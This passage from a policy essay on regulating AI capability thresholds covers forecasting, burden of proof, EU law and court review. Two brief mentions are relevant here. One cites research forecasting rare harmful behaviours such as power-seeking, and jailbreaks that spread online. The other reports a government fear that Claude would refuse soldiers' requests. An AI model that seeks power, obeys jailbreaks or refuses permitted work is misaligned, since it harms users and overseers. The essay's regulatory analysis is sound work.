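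Naam also says that real-world progress is slower, at least at 80% reliability. At lower success rates, progress doesn't look slow in OpenAI's figures. In March, its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a similar success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam's case seems stronger on the level of real-world capability than on how fast it is improving.

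His objection is also serious for a threshold about automating AI research, where much of the work is deciding what to try, but weaker for one about hacking, where success is usually as clear in a real attack as in an automatic test. Even within research, success rates at OpenAI ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models. A regulator should extend the trend for the tasks closest to the threshold, even if a broader benchmark has more data.

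The public record can also lag behind what companies already have. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and examined three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. If that is right, extending an old trend is particularly risky, because each model may shorten the wait for the next.

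Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold of a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Others may disagree about whether a doubling is dramatic, but an outsider who followed only released models would have had little reason to ask. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A regulator should ask for scores from internal models and plot those.

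### Rare behaviour at the scale of real use

A model can also surprise a regulator without changing, because millions of users will send requests that nobody tried in testing. Even if a harmful action had never appeared in the 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI replayed with Astra, it could still plausibly occur about 55 times in a million tasks.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small sample of requests to predict risk in a much larger set. The method estimates the chance that each request would produce the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. Most of these chances are tiny, but some are much larger than others. The method uses the riskiest requests in the sample to predict how risky the worst one would be in the larger set. Engineers similarly use a few decades of river levels to estimate the worst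 flood in a century.

The calculation relies on a regularity in the extremes. If *p* is the chance of harm from the riskiest of *n* requests, −log *p* shrinks by a constant proportion each time *n* is multiplied by ten. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^8 chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10^6. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter, the forecast is:

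| Requests | Chance of harm from the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues tested the method by making forecasts from small sets of requests and comparing them with results from larger ones. The forecasts worked for sets up to 1,000 times as large, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

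This method assumes that later requests will resemble those in the sample. That may be roughly true of ordinary customers' requests, particularly if the developer draws the sample from real use, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. It won't be true of criminals' requests, because criminals look for requests that work and share them. If someone posts a successful jailbreak online, a request that was one in a million may become common within days. A regulator could use the method to forecast accidents and casual misuse, but for determined attackers it should build the sample from attack attempts and still treat the resulting estimate as too low. It would also have to make a new forecast whenever the developer changed the model.

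### Asking experts

For questions without a trend or a sample, a regulator can ask people who know the field, but their record on AI is discouraging. One forecast collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, was for a score of 14% on a coding benchmark, and a model scored 33%. In a 2025 study by the institute on biological risk, most experts expected models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. Testing soon suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so.

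People who work on AI full time have made similar mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3. The two may not have measured the same thing, but the top of Greenblatt's range equals the bottom of METR's. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee no longer thought that agents might still fail half of 24-hour software tasks at the end of 2026, and guessed that their horizon would exceed 100 hours.

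These forecasts all underestimated progress, but commentators are probably more likely to write about a forecast that progress overtook than about one that came true. Naam gives counterexamples, such as the *AI 2027* scenario, which he says greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could handle. A regulator should ask experts to forecast a specific result on a specific test rather than simply double whatever they say, because people who underestimate benchmark scores may still overestimate what those scores will mean in practice.

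The regulator should also ask for a range. If a forecaster predicts only "14%" and the model scores 33%, nobody can tell whether the forecaster was badly overconfident or had thought 33% quite possible. If the forecaster had given a 90% chance that the score would be between 8% and 20%, the result would count heavily against them.

### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check yet

A regulator cannot verify a forecast when the developer makes it, but it can require one that is specific enough to check later. The developer should give a probability, a date and the test that will settle the forecast, including the test's computing budget. For example, it might forecast a 10% chance that its best internal model will complete AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment in at least five of ten attempts by 31 December. The regulator should record the forecast when it receives it and run the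 test itself on that date. Otherwise the developer could make its forecast come true by testing late or badly.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Suppose two developers forecast a crossing, and it happens:

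*Developer A said 10%: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81*
*Developer B said 60%: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16*

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the model had not crossed, A would have scored 0.01 and B 0.36, so a single result is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster.

On average, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting the probability it believes. If A believed the chance was 60%, it could expect a score of 0.49 from saying 10% and 0.24 from saying 60%, and lower scores are better. But a company might accept a bad score if the low forecast let it put off expensive safeguards for six months, so the regulator has to penalize inaccurate forecasts.

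A regulator can widen the safety margin for developers whose past forecasts were overconfident. Suppose a developer forecast on three occasions that its models' time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.5 before the next test, and the actual factors were 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4. In the worst miss, growth was 1.6 times the forecast (2.4/1.5). If the developer forecasts 1.5 again, the regulator should plan for 2.4 (1.5 × 1.6), because with so few results the worst miss is a safer guide than the average. If the threshold is 24 hours, the safeguards would then apply from a time horizon of 10 hours (24/2.4) instead of 16 (24/1.5). The developer could get a smaller margin by forecasting more accurately.

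The EU's AI Office could start scoring developers' forecasts now. Signatories to the Code must give the office their unredacted frameworks, including the timeline estimates, within five business days of approving them, and every update must include a date, a version number and a list of changes. Developers can revise their forecasts freely because the Code treats information about future developments as subject to change, but the office could keep and score each version. It may lack the staff to do this. When the chairs who drafted the safety chapter presented the final text, they warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow the frontier of AI development, and proposed a foresight unit.

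Any such record will be thin for years, because models rarely cross thresholds. If a developer gives five separate crossings a 10% chance each and two of them happen, that is weak evidence of overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time, would see at least two out of five about 8% of the time. Four out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since luck alone would produce at least that many only about 1% of the time. But these calculations treat crossings as independent, and one new training method could push several models over their thresholds in the same month, so the regulator would learn less than the percentages suggest. Regulators can build a record faster by also asking for quarterly forecasts of ordinary test scores, though a developer that predicts those well may still be poor at predicting attacks.

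Sudden jumps are harder to deal with. AISI saw a large one between two versions of Mythos Preview, and changing two settings tripled another model's score on a puzzle benchmark. Nobody could have predicted either jump from a trend line. Under the Code, developers must already run quick tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools a model can use. A regulator worried about jumps should require triggers tied to changes in the model and its harness, and order a new test as soon as such a change occurs, even if the last forecast put the crossing a year away.

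## Who must prove what, and how sure the regulator must be

After the tests and forecasts, a regulator may still think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. Whether the regulator should then impose the safeguards depends on the burden and standard of proof. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before accepting a claim.

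### When the burden decides the case

If the standard is "more likely than not", who has the burden of proof matters in theory only when the evidence is exactly balanced. If there is a 30% chance that a model crosses the threshold, a regulator that has to prove a crossing fails, and a developer that has to prove there was no crossing succeeds, because 70% is more than half.

A stricter standard changes this. Suppose the side with the burden must make the decision-maker at least 90% sure:

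| Probability of a crossing | Result if the regulator must prove it | Result if the developer must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 30% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 70% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 95% | Crossed | Crossed |

If the law requires 90% certainty, the side with the burden of proof loses whenever the probability that the model crosses the threshold is between 10% and 90%. Weak evidence usually leaves the probability in that range, so a legislature that demands such strong proof often decides the outcome when it chooses who must provide it.

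The burden of proof also matters at the lower standard, because someone has to run the tests that produce a figure like 30%. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the decision-maker. If the regulator bears both and has no test results, it loses, however dangerous the model is. If the developer bears both, it must pay for the tests or accept the safeguards.

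### How likely is likely enough

A regulator can work out a suitable standard from the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed crossing. If the regulator treats the threshold as crossed, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it treats the threshold as not crossed, its expected loss is *pM*. It should treat the threshold as crossed when the second loss is larger:

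*pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)*

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, the ordinary standard in civil cases. Criminal courts set a much higher cutoff. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies a cutoff of 10/11, or about 91%.

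*M* should include only the damage that the safeguards would have prevented, minus their cost, rather than all the damage that a dangerous model might do. Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold brings a 2% chance of a $10 billion attack, an expected loss of $200 million, and that safeguards cost $10 million and prevent half of that loss. A false alarm wastes $10 million. A missed crossing gives up $100 million of protection but saves the $10 million, so *M* is $90 million and the cutoff is 10%. If the safeguards prevent only a tenth of the loss, *M* falls to $10 million and the cutoff rises to 50%. A developer could therefore argue that its weak safeguards justify a higher cutoff, and the regulator's sensible response would be to require better safeguards or delay the release.

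A 10% cutoff for the regulator sets the same standard as requiring the developer to show with at least 90% confidence that its model has not crossed the threshold. If both sides agree on the probability, the two rules give the same result, but they differ in who has to produce the evidence.

### Who puts a price on the mistakes

The formula needs values for *F* and *M*. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of precautions should count, and choosing how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Regulators in other industries have set such limits. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours, and British nuclear regulators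 treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable.

Those industries can estimate their risks much better than AI developers can estimate theirs. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using limits on risk mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and warn that companies may produce artificially low risk estimates to stay under a limit. Companies would have a similar reason to exaggerate *F*. They know more about it than anyone else, since it includes their lost sales and extra computing, so a regulator should ask for the records behind their figure. The regulator should also include harm to customers in *F*. For example, Axios reports that when Astra's safeguards wrongly flag a task sent through the API, the task stops, while a ChatGPT user may get a chance to review it.

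A regulator that doesn't know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can still use a range. If it thinks a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad, the cutoff is between 20% and 5%. A model with a 40% chance of having crossed the threshold is above every cutoff in that range, and one with a 2% chance is below them all. The regulator needs a more precise comparison only for the models in between, and for those, running another test may be cheaper.

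The formula works badly if *M* has no limit. A regulator that counts human extinction as an infinite loss gets a cutoff of zero, and would have to restrict every model it could imagine causing a disaster. Regulators therefore need some minimum of evidence before they apply the formula.

### Europe's presumption above 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act uses an easily measured number, the operations used in training, to shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer may try to rebut this presumption for a particular model.

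*Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the deadline can pass before training ends. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), tell developers to estimate total training compute before the main run starts. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

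The developer may send arguments against the classification with its notification. The Commission says the developer has the burden of producing evidence against the presumption, and lawyers at the firm Orrick read the guidelines the same way in *EU Commission* (2025). A developer can submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

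Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and the Commission asks whether these "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" suggests that a developer with a merely plausible case will lose. Neither the law nor the guidelines express the standard of proof as a probability.

Safeguards don't exempt a developer from having to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks, because the Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses them. This separates what a model can do from how well the company controls it.

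The developer's duties apply while the Commission considers its arguments, and end only when the developer learns that the Commission has accepted them. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. The Commission can later withdraw its acceptance if the facts change substantially or the developer's information was misleading.

For a model below 10^25, the Commission has to make the case itself, using the criteria in an annex to the Act. If it designates the model, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision.

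The European presumption has a weakness as a test of danger, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones instead of with a fixed level of ability. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the leaders. As the leaders improve, a model could escape classification even though it is as good at hacking as one that caused wide alarm a year earlier.

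The method would work for capability thresholds, though. A regulator could presume that a model crosses a biological threshold if it beats expert virologists on a written test, and let the developer rebut this with a trial in which novices use the model in a laboratory. The test is quick and the trial is slow and expensive, so it makes sense for the regulator to use the test result to decide who must pay for a trial.

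### When a developer "cannot rule out" a crossing

Some developers already use a similar rule voluntarily. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without determining that the model needed them, because it could no longer clearly rule out the dangerous abilities in question. In effect, the company took on the burden of proving that the model was below the threshold.

Taken literally, the phrase would cover every model, since no finite number of failed tests can prove that a model's success rate is zero. Developers seem to use it only when they have some positive evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, though they rarely say how much.

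OpenAI's assessment of Astra's biological abilities shows how flexible this can be. After adjustment for refusals, the model beat the pass mark on three of the four tests for the High level. It scored 45% on the fourth, where the pass mark was 54%. OpenAI concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High, and said that laboratory trials might change this. But in its summary of the same assessment, OpenAI said it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level, so someone who read only the summary would not know that the classification was precautionary.

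For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI in effect required evidence that Astra had reached the level, rather than evidence that it had not. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. On one test, about a virus used to deliver gene therapies, Astra scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI calls its cutoffs preliminary and its results a lower bound, so it could have said that it was unable to rule out the Critical level either. It may have had good reason not to, since Astra was much further from the cutoff on some of the other tests. But OpenAI does not explain how close a model must come to the cutoffs before it is treated as Critical as a precaution.

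### Astra between 7 August and 1 September

OpenAI took 25 days to move from a precaution to a finding on Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It based this on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments, but published no scores. It nevertheless introduced isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the weights and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

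On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold. The two conditions for the Critical level had not changed, so the company must have become more confident about the model. OpenAI said it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations, and this time it described some of them, including the results on both editions of ExploitBench and the attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

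These attacks are the strongest published evidence for the change, because they closely resemble what the threshold describes. But OpenAI did not date the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it already knew about these attacks on 7 August. The new edition of ExploitBench covers flaws disclosed between June and August, so OpenAI probably finished it around the time of the first announcement or later. The public record shows why OpenAI considers Astra Critical, but not what changed its mind. A regulator should ask for a dated list of results, and for the probability OpenAI's advisers would have given on each date.

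The outside test results show how much the burden of proof could have mattered. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, including previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It solved none of the seven hardest. A regulator that had to prove from these results alone that Astra crossed the threshold would probably have failed, because the threshold requires success against hardened targets. But if the developer had to prove that Astra did not cross it, explaining away the 86 successes would have been at least as hard.

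OpenAI had imposed many of its strictest controls before it made the finding, which is a good reason to allow precautions on weaker evidence. But a company could stay at "cannot rule out" indefinitely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires extra safeguards for a model that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level, but it ties the commitment to halt development to the Critical level itself. A developer that never made the finding could look cautious and argue that the halt did not apply.

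### What courts have required before a regulator can act

The US Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the regulator in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers exposed to far more than 10 parts per million. The agency assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

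Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that the agency first had to show that the existing limit probably exposed workers to a significant risk. A fifth justice agreed that the new limit was invalid, but on other grounds. An AI regulator under a similar statute could not act merely because nobody had proved a model harmless.

The decision still leaves room for precaution. Stevens did not require the agency to show that any worker would probably die. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. The agency could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. An AI regulator could satisfy such a rule by showing that there was probably at least a 10% chance that a model crossed the threshold, if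 crossing it would be serious enough.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that workers would bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. Later events partly supported him, because the agency carried out the missing risk assessment and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, seven years after the ruling. If a regulator took that long to prove its case about an AI model, almost nobody would still be using the model by then.

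The federal appeals court in Washington had been more willing to accept uncertain evidence in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol under a law covering emissions that "will endanger" public health. Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that the agency had not proved that lead from cars harmed anyone. People also absorbed lead from food, water and paint, and no single study had isolated the effect of exhaust fumes.

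The judges upheld the rule five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that endangering people means exposing them to risk, so the agency did not have to wait for proof of injury. A small chance of grave harm could be enough, as could a larger chance of lesser harm. This is close to the reasoning behind the cost rule. The agency could combine incomplete studies that pointed the same way, but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". Congress endorsed the approach the next year by extending the law to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

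The European Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, set out the minimum evidence for a precaution in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The EU's member states had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic fed to farm animals to make them grow faster. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health, and nobody had shown conclusively that the transfer made people ill.

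The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities need not wait until a risk has fully materialised, but they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" one. They need a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, and the available data must adequately support the concern. The court also held that authorities cannot require a company to prove zero risk, since nobody could do so.

Under *Pfizer*, an AI regulator could probably have restricted Astra on 7 August if it had seen the test results behind OpenAI's announcement. It could not have restricted a model that had failed every relevant capability test merely because some future prompt might reveal a hidden ability. The same rule sensibly requires anyone who enters an infinite *M* in the formula to first produce data showing that the route to disaster is real.

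The three cases involved different laws, so none of them settles the burden of proof for AI. A legislature can set that burden through the wording of its statute. "Presents a significant risk" would invite courts to apply the reasoning in *Benzene*, while "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" would give a regulator more discretion.

### Should the developer carry the burden?

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer holds the evidence and can easily produce more. It has the weights, the logs and the engineers who know which prompts work. Bearing the burden also gives the developer a reason to run tests, because it would otherwise benefit from every test that nobody runs. Drug makers already bear this burden, since they must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it.

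A developer can't show that its model will never break into a hardened network, but it may be able to show that the success rate is probably below 1% on agreed targets with an agreed budget. The regulator has to say in advance what rate it will accept, or it can always ask for one more test. Developers may object that nobody can prove a negative. That is a good objection to a law that requires proof of no danger at all, and the court in *Pfizer* accepted it, but it is weaker against a law that specifies what proof is enough.

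Small firms also object to the cost, since a $1.9 million trial that is a minor expense for OpenAI could bankrupt a start-up. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that training cost rises with compute, so a rule that applies only above a high compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. The European guidelines also help firms that adapt other companies' models. As a rough guide, such a firm takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

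The protection for small firms will become riskier over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a firm could match a three-year-old model with a sixteenth of the compute. Exempting every small training run would eventually exempt some dangerous models. It would be better to keep the duty and reduce its cost, for example by having a government institute run the tests for small firms.

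Over-triggering is the hardest objection to answer. A regulator with a 10% cutoff will be wrong about nine in ten of the models that only just reach it, which is an intended result of the cost rule. But if many harmless models are labelled "crossed", security teams will stop paying attention to the label, and developers will treat it as paperwork. The regulator can avoid some of this by labelling models it has found to have crossed separately from those it is treating as crossed for now, and by publishing its probability for each model.

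### Time limits and withheld evidence

A determination made on weak evidence should expire. A regulator could impose safeguards for 90 days, name the tests that would settle the question, and let the safeguards lapse unless it gives reasons for renewing them. Heim and Koessler similarly accept precautions based on compute alone if developers can later remove those that prove unnecessary. The European Commission also had to review the ban in *Pfizer* by the end of 2000.

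A time limit reduces the harm from a false alarm because the unnecessary restriction ends sooner. It reduces the harm from a miss by less, since a thief can copy the weights in a day. Under the cost rule, a regulator can therefore justify a temporary measure at a lower probability than a permanent one. The measure has to come before release if the developer plans to publish the weights.

A developer might respond by delaying the tests until the 90 days run out. The regulator should be able to stop the clock while it waits for evidence it has requested. It should also be able to draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes that withheld evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. The judge told the jury to assume they were of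 the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

How much a refusal proves depends on whether the developer could have an innocent reason for it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed, and asks for the log of an unpublished test. If developers would refuse 60% of the time when the model had crossed and 10% of the time when it had not, a refusal raises the probability to 60%:

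*(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6*

If developers with harmless models would refuse 40% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the same refusal raises the probability that the model is dangerous to only about 27%. So the regulator should first offer to read the log on the developer's premises, under strict confidentiality. If the developer still refuses, there are far fewer innocent explanations. A developer that never ran the test has withheld nothing, and the regulator should order it to run the test before drawing any inference.

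## How closely courts should review the law, the facts and the forecast

A developer that disagrees with a determination can usually ask a court to overturn it. The standard of review sets how much of the regulator's work the judge redoes, from deciding the question afresh to checking only that the regulator had a sensible reason. It is separate from the standard of proof, which sets how sure the regulator must be. For example, a regulator might need to be 90% sure that a model has crossed a threshold, while the court asks only whether a reasonable official could have been that sure on the same evidence.

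Courts should apply different standards of review to the regulator's legal interpretations, factual findings and predictions. Reviewing everything afresh would require judges to assess exploit code themselves, while deferring on everything would let the regulator change what the statute means. American courts already treat law, facts and predictions differently, so a regulator's decision will be easier to defend if it keeps them separate.

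### What American courts ask about each part

Judges decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring boat owners challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on board. Lower courts had upheld the rule under *Chevron*, a forty-year-old doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine. Judges must now find the best reading, although they may give some weight to the agency's view, especially if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

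If an AI regulator decides that "hardened" covers any computer with up-to-date software, a court can reject that reading even if it is reasonable. But Congress can still give the choice to the agency, either explicitly or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then checks that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned sensibly. A court would have much less to decide if the law said "hardened targets, as the regulator defines them" instead of just "hardened targets".

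Courts commonly review findings of fact by asking whether the record contains "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the finding, even if the judge disagrees with it. This test can be undemanding. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert told a social security hearing how many jobs existed that a disabled man could still do, relying partly on private surveys that she would not hand over. The Supreme Court held that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence, depending on the circumstances. An AI regulator could cite the case if it relied on an evaluator's secret test tasks, though a judge might still ask why the regulator had not shown the developer at least a sample.

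Courts give agencies the most leeway on technical predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, when licensing power plants, that sealed nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment, though nobody could know this. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that a court should generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The commission had strengthened its case by admitting the uncertainty and overestimating other releases to compensate.

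An agency can still lose in court over a prediction if it explains the prediction badly. Less than three weeks later, the same justices decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The road safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, predicting that drivers would detach the belts. That forecast may have been right, but the court set the decision aside because, among other things, the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

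*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) gives agencies similar freedom to decide how far to look. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court thought the board should have examined the extra drilling and refining more closely. The Supreme Court disagreed and told judges to accept such choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An AI regulator could use this to defend its decision to stop after examining twelve routes to harm instead of twenty. But the environmental law in that case only required the board to study the consequences, so a court may well want more from a regulator that blocks a product.

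In all these cases, American courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it decided. If a regulator restricts a model because of a hacking test and the test turns out to be faulty, the regulator's lawyers can't defend the decision by citing a biology test that the regulator hadn't considered at the time.

### When the facts are agreed but the label is not

A court also needs a standard for mixed questions, such as whether two successful break-ins make a model able to attack "many" hardened systems. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), a bankrupt company needed the vote of a creditor who was not an insider. A retired surgeon had bought a $2.76 million claim for $5,000 from one of the company's officers, with whom he was in a romantic relationship. The bankruptcy judge decided he was not an insider because the two had dealt at arm's length.

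The Supreme Court held that the standard of review for a mixed question depends on the kind of work needed to answer it. A reviewing court should decide afresh if it mainly has to develop a legal rule that will guide later cases. It should defer to whoever heard the evidence if the answer mainly requires weighing the details of one case, as it did with the surgeon's deal.

*Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) is closer to AI regulation than *Lakeridge* because it came after *Loper Bright* and involved an agency's decision rather than a trial judge's. A man from El Salvador said that a hitman had been pursuing him, and the immigration authorities held that his experiences did not amount to "persecution". He argued that judges should decide this for themselves because nobody disputed the facts. The Supreme Court held that courts must apply the substantial-evidence standard. It relied on an immigration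 statute that makes the agency's findings binding unless any reasonable decision-maker would have to disagree, so the result may not carry over to an AI law without such a clause.

In a dispute about a threshold, a court will probably want to settle how many successes count as "many", because the answer would bind every developer. It will probably have less reason to settle whether a particular browser was hardened on the day of the test, since that concerns only one case.

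### One determination, reviewed part by part

Suppose a statute lets a regulator delay the release of any model that "can break into hardened computer systems without human help", if the delay is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. The regulator delays a model for 90 days, and the developer sues.

| What the regulator decided | What the court asks | An error that could sink the decision |
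|---|---|---|
| "Hardened" means fully updated, with standard protections on | Is this the best reading of the statute? | Another clause shows that "hardened" also requires a team of defenders |
| The model broke into 6 of 20 such systems | Could a reasonable person accept this on the whole record? | Logs show that three of the six had protections switched off |
| Six successes are enough to show that it "can" | Is the dispute about the general rule or about these six? | Last month, another developer's model had ten successes and passed |
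| There is at least a 10% chance that criminals would use it to shut down a hospital within a year | Did the regulator weigh the important evidence and explain its reasoning? | The regulator relied on test scores alone and ignored who could get access |
| A 90-day delay is reasonably necessary | Did the regulator consider the obvious alternatives? | It never considered releasing the model only to vetted security firms |

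An adverse ruling on the first row can make the other rows irrelevant. If the court decides that a hardened system must have active defenders, and none of the 20 systems had any, then even a perfect set of logs would not show how the model performs against a hardened system. A regulator that expects a dispute over the meaning of "hardened" can run a few of the tests with defenders present. It can then say that it would have reached the same result on either reading.

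In the second row, by contrast, if three of the six successes no longer count, the court should ask the regulator to decide whether the remaining three are enough, rather than decide that itself. On the forecast, a judge who thinks the chance is nearer 3% than 10% may still have to uphold the decision, provided the regulator considered how criminals would get access, what they would want and how often the model would fail when they used it.

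Whether a restriction stays in force while the agency reconsiders it can matter more than who wins the case. American courts can return a faulty decision to an agency without cancelling it. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, said that the choice depends on how serious the faults are and how disruptive cancelling the decision would be. If a court cancels a restriction over a gap in the paperwork when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the result could be irreversible. Where the fault looks repairable, the court should normally keep the restriction for a few weeks and set a deadline for a new decision.

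### What the Department of War predicted about Claude

The closest precedent for judicial review of a government's prediction about an AI model is *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 25 September 2026. The case concerned supply-chain risk, the danger that someone will tamper with technology the government buys. It did not involve a capability threshold. The department feared that Claude would refuse to do what soldiers needed, which is almost the opposite of a concern about dangerous capabilities.

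The dispute began when the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) sought a contract term allowing it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the term, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

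Hegseth acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law lets the head of an agency exclude a product after finding in writing that a supply-chain risk makes the exclusion necessary for national security, and that no milder step would reasonably be enough. The law defines the risk as the possibility that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to interfere with how it works. The agency normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the supplier afterwards.

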